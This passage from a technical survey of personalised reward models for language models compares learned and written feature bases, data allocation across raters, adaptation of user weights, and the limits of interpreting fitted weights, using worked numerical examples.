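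Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start their model, PReF, from a better guess. They arrange the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then apply a singular value decomposition. This standard technique rewrites the table as a sum of simpler tables, in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The simpler tables that account for most of the original come first.

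Suppose three users each judge three pairs of replies, and every pair has a short reply and a long one. The first two users always pick the short reply. The third picks the long reply twice and the short one once. In the table below, +1 means the user picked the short reply and −1 means the user picked the long one, though Shenfeld and colleagues use 1 and 0. The left half shows the users' choices, and the right half shows the first component's approximation of them.

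| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 1, rebuilt | Pair 2, rebuilt | Pair 3, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| User 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| User 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.35 |

The component gives the users weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : −0.56 and the pairs scores in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.56. This dimension looks like brevity, though the calculation used no information about the replies. The third user's one short pick counts as an exception, which makes that user's weight smaller in magnitude than the others'.

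PReF uses the numbers for the rows as starting weights and the numbers for the columns as starting score differences. The decomposition minimises squared error in the table and cannot score a new text, so PReF then trains a neural network for φ, together with the weights, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

During this stage, Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the scores or the weights tended to become very large, which hurt the results later on. Fitting the data doesn't prevent this, because multiplying every weight by ten and dividing every score by ten leaves all the rewards unchanged. The remedy is to penalize the sum of the squared weights.

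In theory, PReF's penalty doesn't fully settle the scale, because halving the weights and doubling the scores always reduces the penalty without changing any prediction. In practice, this is presumably prevented by starting training from a sensible point and running it for a limited time. LoRe settles the scale of the weights more directly by making them sum to one. PReF's penalty also doesn't rule out rotations, which mix the dimensions without changing the overall size of the weights.

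Shenfeld and colleagues tested both remedies by training ten models from different random starts. Without the decomposition, the models' accuracy varied much more from one start to another, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also made the results less stable.

The decomposition requires different users to judge the same pairs. PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 real people's opinions of chatbot responses, has no such overlap. If Ana and Ben never see the same pair, a difference between their choices may come from the people or from the pairs. A φ computed from the text can partly make up for this by treating similar pairs alike, but Shenfeld and colleagues considered the problem ill-posed without overlap. They had language models play the participants and add judgements until each prompt had 50, so their PRISM results partly reflect simulated judgements.

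### How many dimensions to keep

In the example with three users, one component accounts for 73% of the table's sum of squares, and a second accounts for the remaining 27%. With both, the model reproduces all nine choices exactly, including the third user's odd one. The second component is an improvement if that choice reflects a real difference between the replies, for example if the long reply in the third pair was unusually poor. If the user clicked the wrong button, the model has only fitted a mistake.

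The same trade-off applies when choosing the rank of larger models. With too few dimensions, the model must treat some people as alike when they differ. With too many, each new user has more weights to estimate from the same number of answers, and φ can encode distinctions that apply to only one person in the training data.

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of dimensions (the rank) on their extended PRISM data, using 40 answers from each new user. Accuracy rose up to about six dimensions and improved little after that. Six dimensions leave almost seven answers for each weight, while twenty would leave two. The sizes of the components in the singular value decomposition also levelled off at around six. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest choosing the rank at the point where the sizes level off, so that a developer wouldn't have to train a separate model for each candidate rank.

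Barreto and colleagues created simulated users by assigning them likes and dislikes for 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. They did not give the model these properties, so it had to learn its own dimensions from the users' choices. Its accuracy barely fell as the users became more varied, but only if it had at least 32 dimensions, well over the 13 used to generate the data. Perhaps the model split some of the properties across several dimensions.

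The rank depends on how tastes vary in the data, so six and 32 can both be right. When likes and dislikes for 13 properties are independent, users can have any combination of them, whereas people who like jargon may often like detail too. Language models playing survey participants may vary even less than the participants do. A developer should therefore choose the rank by testing on users who were not in the training data, with as many answers per user as the finished system will have, rather than copy it from another paper.

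Adding features to a written schema does not make φ harder to train, so in that respect the list can be longer. FaST did equally well with 20 and 40 features on ELIP when Phi was the scorer. On DnD, going from 20 to 40 features left accuracy on new situations about the same (69.4% and 69.3%) but raised accuracy on the situations used for fitting from 75.3% to 78.5%, because the extra weights fit the peculiarities of those situations.

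### Choosing between the two routes

The clearest advantage of a written schema is that people can read it. Thonet and colleagues propose telling users which features affect the assistant's behaviour and letting them opt out of any they dislike. Users can decide whether they want a "humorous tone", but they can't make that decision about the fourth output of a neural network until somebody has worked out what it measures. A readable name can also mislead, since a score for "practicality" may not match what the user means by the word.

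A list of features covers only what its author thought of. GPT-4o's 20 features for ELIP did not include length, even though the responses differed in length by design. A learned basis would probably have included it, because half the users consistently chose the longer response and half the shorter one. But a learned basis can contain only distinctions that mattered to the people in the training data. If none of them cared whether a reply cites sources, nothing in their choices would lead training to create a dimension for it, though a developer could easily add it to a list.

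Scoring errors are harder to repair in a written schema than in learned dimensions. FaST freezes the scores and fits only the weights, so if the scorer can't recognise humour, more answers from the user won't fix that. Joint training can change φ when the scores predict badly. But a learned dimension has no definition to check it against, so a developer will notice a mistake only through wrong predictions. Barreto and colleagues chose properties that a program could calculate exactly for their simulated users, partly because scores from a language model are less certain. Exact calculation is possible for adverbs and punctuation but not for warmth.

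The routes also require work at different stages. FaST needs no training data from other users, but its scorer must process each response 20 times, once per feature, so picking the best of ten candidate replies takes 200 passes. A learned basis needs choices from many people and a training run before anyone can use it. After that, a single pass through the network produces all the scores for a response, so ten candidates need ten passes, and adding a dimension takes almost no extra computation.

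A developer who writes the list of dimensions decides openly what counts as quality, and anyone who sees the list can object. If a language model writes the list, the criteria come from the model, though the developer can still edit them. A learned basis depends more on the people whose choices are used in training, but the training method affects how much influence each person has. LoRe averages each user's loss over their comparisons before summing across users, so a person with 500 comparisons has no more influence than a person with five. PReF sums the loss over all comparisons, which gives more influence to people who answer more. In either model, a small set of dimensions will tend to capture common tastes, because capturing a distinction that matters to one user in a hundred does little to reduce the total loss.

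The developer also decides whom to ask and which responses to show them. In the experiments so far, researchers have often also decided beforehand the tastes behind the choices from which a model learns its dimensions. Barreto and colleagues came up with the 13 properties behind the choices in their experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one of their bases on simulated users whose tastes came from a list of seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite preferences.

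## How much data does each half of the model need?

A developer collecting 1,000 comparisons could get one from each of 1,000 people, 100 from each of ten, or anything in between. The choice matters mostly for φ, the shared half of the model, because φ has to work for people whose answers weren't used in training. The other half, a new user's weights, depends on that user's own answers, and the aim is to need as few answers as possible.

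### More people or more answers from each

Barreto and colleagues call the seen users raters. They ask how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its average loss over everyone who might use it. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the future users, answer n questions each, and the loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for a given model is at most

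(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one user's answers, averaged over users. V_between measures how much users' average losses differ from one another. Asking each rater more questions reduces only the error from V_within. With only ten raters, the model may do better or worse on them than on everyone else, however many questions they answer.

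Suppose both variances are 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so the limit holds with 95% probability. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,000 answers.

| Raters (m) | Answers from each (n) | (V_within/n + V_between)/m | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.0101 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

The third column also equals V_within/(nm) + V_between/m. The within-user part depends only on the total number of answers, and the between-user part only on the number of raters. For a fixed number of answers, the limit is therefore lowest when every answer comes from a different person. The third column falls about fiftyfold from top to bottom, but the limit falls only about elevenfold because the variances are under a square root. Unlimited answers from ten raters would still leave the limit at 0.42.

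V_between depends on the model as well as on the population. It is large for a single reward that suits the majority, because the loss is low for most users and high for the rest, and smaller for a personalised model that suits everyone about equally well. But a personalised model is also more flexible, so training has more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. Barreto and colleagues give a second bound, for the model that training selects, which replaces 2/δ inside the logarithm with 2N/δ, where N is the number of meaningfully different models that training could choose from. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, even a large increase in flexibility raises the limit only moderately.

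Predictions for unseen users improved when the number of simulated raters rose from 20 to 100, as the bound would suggest. But training also grew longer in proportion, so each rater supplied about the same number of answers. The 100 raters therefore gave about five times as many answers in total as the 20, and the experiment can't show how best to divide a fixed number of answers among raters.

The bound also assumes that raters and future users come from the same population. In another simulation, Barreto and colleagues drew the two groups from populations with different tastes. Both the personalised model and the single reward did worse, but the single reward's performance fell far more, presumably because adaptation can correct the weights for each new user, whereas the single reward still reflects the raters' average taste.

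### Why one answer each is not enough

Asking 1,000 people one question each, as a literal reading of the table suggests, would suit a single reward but not a shared-feature model, which also has to fit each rater's weights. If a rater has eight signed weights and has judged one pair, some setting of the weights explains the choice whatever φ is, as long as the two responses differ on at least one dimension of φ. A thousand such raters would therefore provide almost no evidence for one φ over another. Restricting the weights helps somewhat, but only because it makes the raters more alike.

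Barreto and colleagues reconcile the bound with this problem by treating adaptation as part of the model. For each user, the model fits the weights on a sample of that user's answers and then predicts a different answer. The bound then applies to φ alone, but each rater has to supply the extra answers.

Suppose fitting the weights takes 30 answers per rater, the usual number in their experiments. A budget of 1,000 answers then covers 32 raters with one further answer each, and the variance term is about 0.006. With five further answers each, the budget covers only 28 raters, but the term falls to about 0.004. Once a rater has answered 30 questions, a few more use little of the budget compared with recruiting someone new. On these assumptions, it is best to ask each rater about 35 questions.

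PReF also uses up answers because it needs several users to judge the same pairs. At 50 judgements per prompt, as in the extended PRISM data of Shenfeld and colleagues, 1,000 answers would cover 20 prompts, which is very little variety for a φ that has to score text on any subject. This overlap is easy to get with simulated users, since a program can have any of them judge any pair, but with real people each repeated judgement takes the place of one on a new pair.

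The same group found that more training data and larger networks both improved φ. Network size mattered less as the amount of data grew, so a developer with plenty of comparisons may not need a large network.

### Raters whose weights differ

Having many raters is little use if they all want the same thing. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) works out how varied their weights need to be. In Kang's main setting, a system repeatedly receives a prompt from a user, offers several responses and records which one the user picks. It then refits φ and everyone's weights. Kang measures mistakes by regret, which is the user's true reward for the best response minus their true reward for the response that the fitted model ranks first.

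According to Kang, if the users are diverse enough, the total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even with a simple method that always favours the responses it currently rates highest. Without that diversity, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically over time. For a dataset collected in advance from diverse enough users, the number of answers needed to bring the expected regret below ε grows only as log(1/ε), so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about as many additional answers as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01.

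Let e(x,y) be the error in a candidate φ, meaning its scores for a response minus the true scores. For a user with weights w_u, the reward is then off by w_u · e(x,y). Kang's diversity condition applies to every candidate whose user weights are close to the true ones but which still recommends some wrong responses. For all of these candidates, the average of (w_u · e)² over users and responses must stay above some positive number. In other words, the users' weights need to span only the directions in which an error could change someone's best response.

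The theorem assumes that people's true rewards have exactly the form w_u · φ, that their choices follow the logit formula, that there are finitely many users, and that the candidate models form a bounded, continuous family. Its most demanding assumption is that, for almost every prompt, each user has one best response that beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. With such a margin, a slightly inaccurate model still ranks the best response first, so mistakes can stop altogether. The assumption can hardly be literally true of free text, where two long replies may differ by a single comma. Kang defends it as a convention for ignoring differences too small for people to notice.

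For example, suppose the true dimensions are brevity and warmth, and every rater has the same weights, (1, 1). Their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores, so training can learn the sum but has no information about either dimension separately. The sum is enough to predict these raters' choices, but not those of a new rater who likes brevity and dislikes warmth, with weights (1, −1). Given a response scoring (0.9, 0.1) and one scoring (0.1, 0.9), the new rater chooses the first 83% of the time. Both responses have a sum of 1, so the fitted model predicts 50%. No weight on the sum can change that prediction, even after thousands of answers from the new rater.

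Kang measures regret over the same users who supply the answers. The requirement is stricter for new users, because the raters' weights must also cover the trade-offs that matter to people outside the dataset.

If one more group of raters had weights (1, 0.5), the two groups' rewards would be enough to reconstruct the newcomer's, since −3 times (1, 1) plus 4 times (1, 0.5) is (1, −1). But if the errors in the two groups' estimated rewards are independent and equally large, the error in the newcomer's reward is five times as large. If the second group had weights (1, 0.9), the multipliers would be −19 and 20, and the error would be about 28 times as large. Raters who differ only slightly therefore still satisfy the condition, but they would have to answer very many questions for an accurate reconstruction. LoRe could not use either reconstruction, because its weights can't be negative.

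This gives a developer another reason to recruit many raters. If 1% of the population shares the newcomer's taste, a random sample of ten people will include none of them about 90% of the time. That chance falls to 37% for a sample of 100 and almost zero for a sample of 1,000. Deliberately recruiting people with unusual tastes might be cheaper, if the developer can identify them.

### Fitting the new user's weights

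With φ fixed, adaptation is a logistic regression with one coefficient per dimension. The loss for an answer is −log σ(w · d), where d is the list of score differences between the chosen response and the rejected one. If w moves in some direction v, the curvature of the loss along the way is

p(1 − p)(v · d)²,

where p = σ(w · d) is the probability that the model gives to the user's choice. Neither this expression nor a sum of such terms over several answers can be negative, which is why the problem is convex.

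The curvature also measures how much an answer reveals about the weights in direction v. It is zero when the two responses don't differ in that direction, and small when the model could already predict the choice. Suppose a user's weight on brevity is 1 and the responses in each pair differ only by one point of brevity. The curvature is then about 0.2 per answer, and the standard error of the fitted weight is about 0.7 after ten answers, 0.4 after 30 and 0.2 after 100. Ten answers would barely distinguish this user from someone who doesn't care about brevity. When several weights are unknown, some of the information is needed to tell them apart.

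### How many answers simulated users needed

Barreto and colleagues tested adaptation on 500 unseen, simulated users. Each user likes or dislikes each of 13 text properties, so there are 8,192 possible users. Besides length and adverbs, the properties include the share of characters that are vowels and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Users always pick the response with the higher total score, so their choices contain no noise. In the standard setting, 60 raters supplied the training answers and each property had a 70% chance of being liked.

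The table shows how often the model with 32 learned dimensions predicted an unseen user's choices on test pairs.

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward for everyone was right 62.6% of the time, and the personalised model did worse than that with five answers or fewer. With ten answers it was clearly better, and most of the improvement had come by 30. The jump between five and ten answers is surprisingly large. Barreto and colleagues ran the three smallest sizes as an extension of the main experiment, and the result for 30 answers has a confidence interval of nearly eight points on either side, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

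The evidence that features learned without user labels adapt poorly comes from the same users. With ten answers per user, new weights on the single reward model's features, which were learned without user labels, reached 62.9%, compared with 70.5% for features learned with them. But the single model's features required 1,024 weights per user and the others only 32, so some of the difference probably comes from fitting so many weights to ten answers. A fairer test would first reduce the single model's features to 32.

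Other methods did worse. One, which refits a small network on top of the language model as well as the users' weights, reached at most 55.4% with ten answers and 57.1% with 100. Barreto and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, ten of a user's choices and asked them to predict the next one. The two models did no better than guessing. Their predictions may have reflected a general standard of answer quality, which has little to do with counting vowels. When the simulated user cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, Gemini was right 63% of the time without any examples and 62% with ten.

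Shenfeld and colleagues simulate users with simpler tastes. Each user has only two traits, drawn from the list of seven attributes, which gives 84 possible users. A language model plays each user and judges 100 pairs. They test PReF on both new users and new prompts, and compare it with two other designs for personal rewards. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses a user's choices into a code, and PAL represents each user as an ideal point.

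| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper is inconsistent about what these numbers measure. The text gives them as AUC-ROC, which measures how well predicted preferences separate the two possible choices, with 50% for guessing, but the caption gives them as win rates over an unpersonalised model's responses. Either way, PReF and VPL are level at five answers, and only PReF keeps improving. A neural network that has learned to guess a user's taste from a few examples can do well immediately, while fitted weights benefit more from additional answers.

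PReF also did better than a single reward after only five answers. Its simulated users have two traits to discover and Barreto and colleagues' have 13, which probably explains much of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers as PReF to do equally well. Learning real people's preferences will probably take more answers than either simulation suggests, because real people are less consistent and researchers didn't choose their tastes from a list.

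### Starting from what most people want

A model can avoid doing worse than the single reward by starting from the population weights and moving away from them only as far as the user's answers justify. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Adaptation then minimises

Σ −log σ(w · d_i) + (β/2)‖w − w̄‖²,

where d_i holds the score differences for answer i, w̄ is the population weights, ‖·‖² is the sum of squares, and β sets the strength of the pull. A user who has answered nothing receives the population reward. The image-generation method in *Personalize at Test Time* penalises deviations from the population weights in this way. PReF penalises ‖w‖² instead, which pulls the weights towards zero, so before any answers it rates all responses equally.

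The pull fades as the user gives more answers. If each answer adds 0.2 to the curvature for a single weight, as before, and β is 2, the two sources count equally after ten answers, and the fitted weight is about halfway between the population's and the one the user's answers alone would suggest. The user's own data count for 80% after 40 answers and 90% after 90. The best value of β depends on how much people differ. If a weight varies across the population with variance s², the natural choice is 1/s², which makes the pull stronger on dimensions where people agree more.

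Shrinkage makes early predictions safer on average but disadvantages unusual users. If everyone else has weights (1, 1), the newcomer with weights (1, −1) would start at (1, 1), and a strong pull toward those weights would take many answers to overcome. This is a reason to estimate β from the spread of the raters' weights rather than simply choose a large value.

Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns the starting weights. It splits each seen user's answers into a small part (10%) and a large part (90%). An inner loop starts from common weights w₀ and takes one gradient step on the small part. An outer loop then measures the loss of the resulting weights on the large part and adjusts both w₀ and φ to reduce it. Training thus mirrors how the model adapts to new users, and it tests the weights on answers that it didn't use to fit them.

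For the logistic loss, one step from w₀ gives

w = w₀ + α Σ (1 − p_i) d_i,

where α is the step size and p_i is the probability that the starting weights gave to choice i. Each answer moves the weights towards the chosen response's advantages, and surprising choices move them further.

Ana's estimated weights start at (3, 1.25, 1), the average of her weights and Ben's. When she chooses A over B, d is (0.2, −0.7, 0.1), and the starting weights give her choice a probability of 46%. With a step size of 1, the new weights are about (3.11, 0.87, 1.05). This one answer moves the accuracy and brevity weights closer to her true weights of (4, 0.5, 1) and raises the predicted probability of choosing A to 53%.

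The learned w₀ may differ from the average weights because the outer loop optimizes it for predictions made after one step. Taking only one step also acts as a kind of shrinkage, since it keeps the weights close to w₀. In a test on real users' choices in PRISM, removing the meta-learning lowered accuracy for unseen users by 1.8 points.

The outer loop also gives more influence to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. In the standard setting, it multiplies a user's loss by 0.5 if that loss equals the median of the current batch, by 0.88 if it is one point higher, and by 0.12 if it is one point lower. This should prevent w₀ and φ from fitting only the majority. It may also waste training on users who answer carelessly, because careless answers can cause a high loss just as rare tastes can. The method uses only two shared dimensions, which keeps the number of weights small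 but limits its ability to represent rare tastes of any kind.

### Asking better questions

The curvature formula suggests another way to save answers, which is to choose the pairs that reveal most. Shenfeld and colleagues add up what the answers so far have revealed in a table of numbers called the Hessian:

H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + βI.

Here d_i d_iᵀ is the table of products of the entries of d_i, and βI adds β to each diagonal entry. PReF looks for the pair whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain, which is the pair whose score differences d make dᵀH⁻¹d largest. It then uses a language model to produce two responses whose score differences roughly match d.

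Suppose β is 1 and a user has answered ten questions about pairs that differ by one point of brevity, each adding 0.2 to H for brevity. H is then 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 for brevity and still 1 for warmth. Another brevity question would have an uncertainty of 1/3 and a warmth question an uncertainty of 1, so PReF would select the warmth question. In an experiment with simulated answers, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

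A developer can also ask people what matters to them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a game about gathering mushrooms, which differ in six features such as colour, shape and smell. Besides choosing between two mushrooms, the player says which one is better on each feature and describes which features decided the choice. The method assumes that the other features didn't affect the choice, so it creates extra comparisons by swapping those features between the two mushrooms while keeping the player's verdict. If only one of the six features mattered, a single answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons.

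In the shared-feature model, swapping a feature between the two responses reverses the sign of its score difference. If a user would make the same choice either way, the extra comparisons push that feature's weight towards zero, because they favour neither a positive nor a negative weight. The user then needs to give many fewer answers if the feature doesn't matter, but people may leave things that matter a little out of their explanations. If Ana said only that she chose A because it was more accurate, the method would push her weight on brevity towards zero, though its true value is 0.5.

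In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that this approach needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons, especially when only one of the six features affected the reward. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Those who described the deciding features did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, though each group had only 12 members. But the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to compute scores from it, so the study shows that people can communicate weights they are given. Working out their own weights may be harder, which was the reason for using comparisons.

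The questions also require named dimensions, so they suit a written schema better than a learned basis. Peng and colleagues add that text features, such as toxicity, are hard to swap between two examples. A reward model could avoid this difficulty by swapping the scores instead of changing the text.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learning to carry objects safely starts with informed estimates of a person's weights and then chooses which questions to ask. It first uses the person's demonstrations to sort a fixed list of features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, sets the irrelevant weights close to zero and treats the neglected weights as unknown. It then asks the person to make the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty most. Unlike PReF's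 rule, this one accounts for whether the robot could already predict the answer.

In simulation, the method earned on average 13% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. Standard active learning started from the uncorrected demonstrations. If a chatbot started with high confidence in the wrong weights for a particular user, it might similarly use its first questions to correct them.

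Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 participants, this improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. But in longer simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit peaked early and then declined. People who attend only to the robot's distance from them reveal how they feel about distance, but not how much of it they would give up to keep a coffee cup upright. User weights describe such trade-offs, so some questions have to ask people to weigh the uncertain feature against features whose weights have already been learned.

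## Can a learned weight be read as how much a person cares?

A learned weight may not show how much a person cares about a feature, because other weights can often predict the same choices and a weight also depends on things unrelated to caring. Ana's weight is 4 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity. A developer might put these numbers on a settings page and tell her that she cares eight times as much about accuracy as about brevity. Researchers who model consumer choices often read weights this way. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a 2010 marketing research paper, takes varying weights to mean that "some consumers care more about some attributes than others".

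### Mixing the dimensions

Suppose a learned basis has two dimensions and a user's weights on them are (3, 1). If we replace the dimensions with their sum and their difference, the user's weights become (2, 1). If one response scores 0.4 higher than another on the first original dimension and 0.2 lower on the second, its reward is higher by 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.0. On the new dimensions it scores 0.2 and 0.6 higher, and its reward is again higher by 2 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0. The two versions give the same reward difference for every pair of responses, so no number of the user's choices could be evidence for one over the other.

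A second user has weights (1, 3) on the original dimensions and (2, −1) on the new ones. On the original dimensions, both users like the same two things and differ only in their priorities, but on the new ones they agree completely about one dimension and have opposite tastes on the other. A learned basis therefore can't show whether people have different priorities or disagree about what is good.

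The penalties that Eldagla and colleagues add to their model don't help, because they too depend only on the products of basis and weights. An analyst could make a learned dimension resemble almost any concept by choosing a suitable mixture, without changing any prediction. The researchers therefore interpret only each user's whole reward and the reward that the population shares.

Given enough varied comparisons, a user's choices determine their whole reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The choices don't determine the constant because people only compare responses to the same prompt. A developer can say that Ana prefers response A to response B by 0.55, but not that she was happier with A than with a response to a different prompt.

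### Units and ranges

Written dimensions can't be mixed in this way because their definitions stay fixed, but they still have units. In transport research, Hess (2026) notes in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes multiplies its weight by 60 and leaves the model unchanged. If a developer divided all brevity scores by ten, Ana's weight on brevity would likewise rise from 0.5 to 5. Converting the weights to percentages doesn't solve the problem, because brevity makes up 9% of her total weight on the old scale and 50% on the new one.

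Decision analysts add that importance is meaningful only relative to a range of outcomes. Whether accuracy is more important than brevity, for example, has no clear answer until someone says how much each would change. In Keeney's formula, the value of each attribute runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, so in the additive form an attribute's constant is the value of moving from worst to best. Analysts can ask for these constants through swing weighting, in which a person imagines an option that is worst on every attribute and says which attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it.

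Multiplying a learned weight by the range of scores among the available responses gives a swing. Good chatbots' answers to an easy factual question might differ by 0.05 in accuracy and 0.9 in brevity. Ana's swings are then 0.2 for accuracy and 0.45 for brevity, so brevity influences her choice more, although its weight is an eighth as large. On a hard question where accuracy ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, her accuracy swing would be 2.8.

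Economists often report exchange rates instead. They divide each weight by the weight on price to find how much a person would pay for a little more of that attribute. Hess notes that any attribute can take the place of price. For a chatbot, it could be length. If each extra word lowers a user's reward by 0.01 and a cited source raises it by 0.5, the source is worth 50 extra words to that user, which is easier to understand than either weight.

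Hess works out the limits of this approach for travel. A person who hardly minds the cost has a weight near zero in the denominator, which makes the exchange rate very large. Similarly, a chatbot user who barely notices length would seem willing to read thousands of words for one source. Exchange rates also vary with the level of an attribute when the reward is not linear in that attribute. If the reward falls with the logarithm of length (with a weight of −1) and a source still adds 0.5, the rate is 50 words per source at a length of 100 words and 200 at a length of 400. When the features are learned, exchange rates still depend on the choice of basis. In the example with two dimensions, the ratio of the user's weights is 3 before mixing and 2 afterwards.

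### Strong preferences or consistent answers

The logistic formula assumes that a choice depends partly on the scores and partly on noise. Let v be the strength of a user's preferences and s their consistency, which is high when there is little noise. The fitted weights are the product:

w = s · v.

A user with v = (2, 1) and s = 1 has the same fitted weights as one with v = (1, 0.5) and s = 2. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the common convention of setting s to one doesn't separate v from s, because choices determine only their product. Ratios of weights avoid this ambiguity because s cancels.

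Noise includes the effect of factors outside the model as well as careless clicking. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that people whose choices depend mostly on such factors get small weights on everything inside the model. Eva, a nurse, might choose mainly by whether an answer would be practical on her ward, which φ doesn't score. Her weights on accuracy, brevity and warmth would all be small, even though her preferences are firm. Someone who finds most answers equally good, or who doesn't read them, could get the same small weights.

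A developer could ask a few questions twice. Eva would mostly repeat her answers, while a careless user would often switch. A user who is close to indifferent would switch too, but would probably still reject an obviously wrong answer, which a careless user might not.

It is harder to work out how much of the variation across a whole population comes from consistency. The generalized multinomial logit model is meant to measure this by multiplying all of a person's weights by a random number that represents consistency. If people differ in consistency, some have larger weights on everything, so the sizes of their weights are correlated. But Hess and Train show that correlations also arise in other ways. Among buyers of efficient appliances, people who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing, which makes the two weights positively correlated. Other buyers want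 rebates because they dislike borrowing, which lowers the correlation. If the estimate is 0.3, the choices don't show how much of it comes from either group or from differences in consistency. The usual version of the model has only one number for correlation, which reflects all of these sources together.

Hess and Rose add that when such a model fits better, it may be only because its distribution of weights is more flexible. They think researchers should be able to separate consistency from taste if they have extra information, such as answers to other questions that also depend on consistency. Their objection also doesn't apply to models that link consistency to measured facts about the person or the task, though a fact that affects consistency may also affect tastes.

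The issue also arises in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method multiplies each reward difference by a number β before applying the logistic function, and developers normally use the same β for every comparison. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) instead learn a distribution for β from the data. They interpret β as preference strength, though they also say that a fixed β treats all choices as equally confident, consistent or decisive, which are different things. They report that letting β vary improved aggregate performance by 11.2 points on one of their two language models. That is a reason to use a flexible β, but by Hess and Rose's argument it doesn't show that β measures how strongly people feel. The method also doesn't estimate a strength for any one user, because it averages over β for each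 comparison without using labels for who made the choice.

### Dimensions that move together

Named dimensions can still be hard to tell apart if they rise and fall together, as jargon and detail often do in technical answers. Suppose that in half of the pairs a user sees, one response leads by 0.5 in jargon and 0.4 in detail, and in the other half it leads by 0.4 and 0.5. If the user's true weights on jargon and detail are (1, 1), the user has a 71% chance of choosing that response in every pair. Weights of (3, −1) would predict 75% for the first half and 67% for the second.

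A hundred answers can't reliably separate these cases. The standard error is about 0.5 for the sum of the two weights and about 4.4 for the difference between them. The developer would know fairly well that the user likes detailed, technical answers but have almost no idea which of the two qualities matters.

A penalty on large weights makes the estimated weights more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. If a user likes jargon and doesn't care about detail, the penalty will tend to give these correlated dimensions roughly equal weights, because the sum of squares is 2 for weights of (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). Correlated dimensions cause even more trouble when one is missing from the list. FaST's 20 features for ELIP leave out length, so a user who wants long answers may receive a large weight on precision.

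It is more efficient to show the user pairs that break the correlation than to collect more answers of the same kind. One such pair is a detailed answer in plain words and a vague one full of jargon. PReF's rule for selecting questions would select such pairs, because its predictions are most uncertain for them.

Eldagla and colleagues found strong overlaps among the concepts they used to interpret rewards. They represented each concept as a direction in a reward model's 4,096-number embedding. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The 11 concepts scored only about 3.5 on a measure that would equal 11 if they were all independent and equally strong. The researchers dropped most of the overlapping concepts when they built simulated users, because users with differently named tastes would otherwise have been nearly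 identical.

Even a whole reward can have unstable weights when its predictions are stable. The same researchers split 941 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset covering five countries, into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The two rewards' scores correlated at 0.92 on new pairs, and each half's choices were predicted almost as well by the other half's reward as by its own. But the cosine between the rewards' weight vectors in the embedding space was only 0.37. Real responses presumably differ very little in many of the embedding's directions, so the choices barely constrain the weights there.

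### Signed and simplex weights

Bose and colleagues use simplex weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. With one dimension, everyone's weight must therefore be 1 and everyone has the same reward, even though the weights look like shares of a person's concern.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users, who disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs of responses. With one dimension, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, while their own model, which allows signed weights, predicted 89%. With two dimensions, LoRe also reached 89%, because it can learn a reward v and its opposite, −v. Weights of a and 1 − a then produce the reward (2a − 1)v, where 2a − 1 is positive for some users and negative for others. The test shows a difference in what the two models can represent with the same number of dimensions. The researchers built the disagreement into the data, so the test doesn't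 measure how often real people have opposite tastes.

Signed and simplex weights also differ when a user answers at random. Signed weights, unlike simplex weights, can all be close to zero, which correctly predicts that the user is equally likely to choose either response. If the scores on two dimensions vary equally and independently, the best simplex weights for random answers are (0.5, 0.5), because spreading the weight makes the predictions less confident. The user then looks like someone who values both dimensions equally.

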